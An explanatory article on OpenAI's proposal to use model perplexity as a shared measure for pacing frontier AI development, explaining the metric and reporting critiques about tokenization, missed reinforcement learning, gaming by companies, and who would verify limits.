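OpenAI suggests comparing companies by their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Its loss at each step is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave the piece that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely options.

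Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but raises two problems. Companies cut text into pieces differently, which changes the score, and they train on different data. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one developer cuts the passage into 100 pieces, the average loss is 2 and the perplexity is 7.4. If the other cuts it into 80, the average loss is 2.5 and the perplexity is 12.2. Measuring the loss per character would fix this example, but differences in training data are harder to correct for.

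The more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It misses reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches the model to solve problems and act as an agent. OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all the progress between them.

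Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It leaves out much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last effect resembles how developers under pressure respond to a strict permission prompt, by taking another route to their goal that the rule doesn't cover.

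The exchange is a small example of competition over openness. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had given figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. OpenAI then released its pretraining scores, although they show rivals where it stands. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and it did within days. But publishing did not slow either company down, so it was much easier than holding back a model.

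OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The choice of checker matters most for the game, because a company that can cross a limit unnoticed for several releases may still benefit overall, even if its rivals eventually respond. Outside evaluators with access to training records could detect violations sooner, and both companies have begun to let some in.
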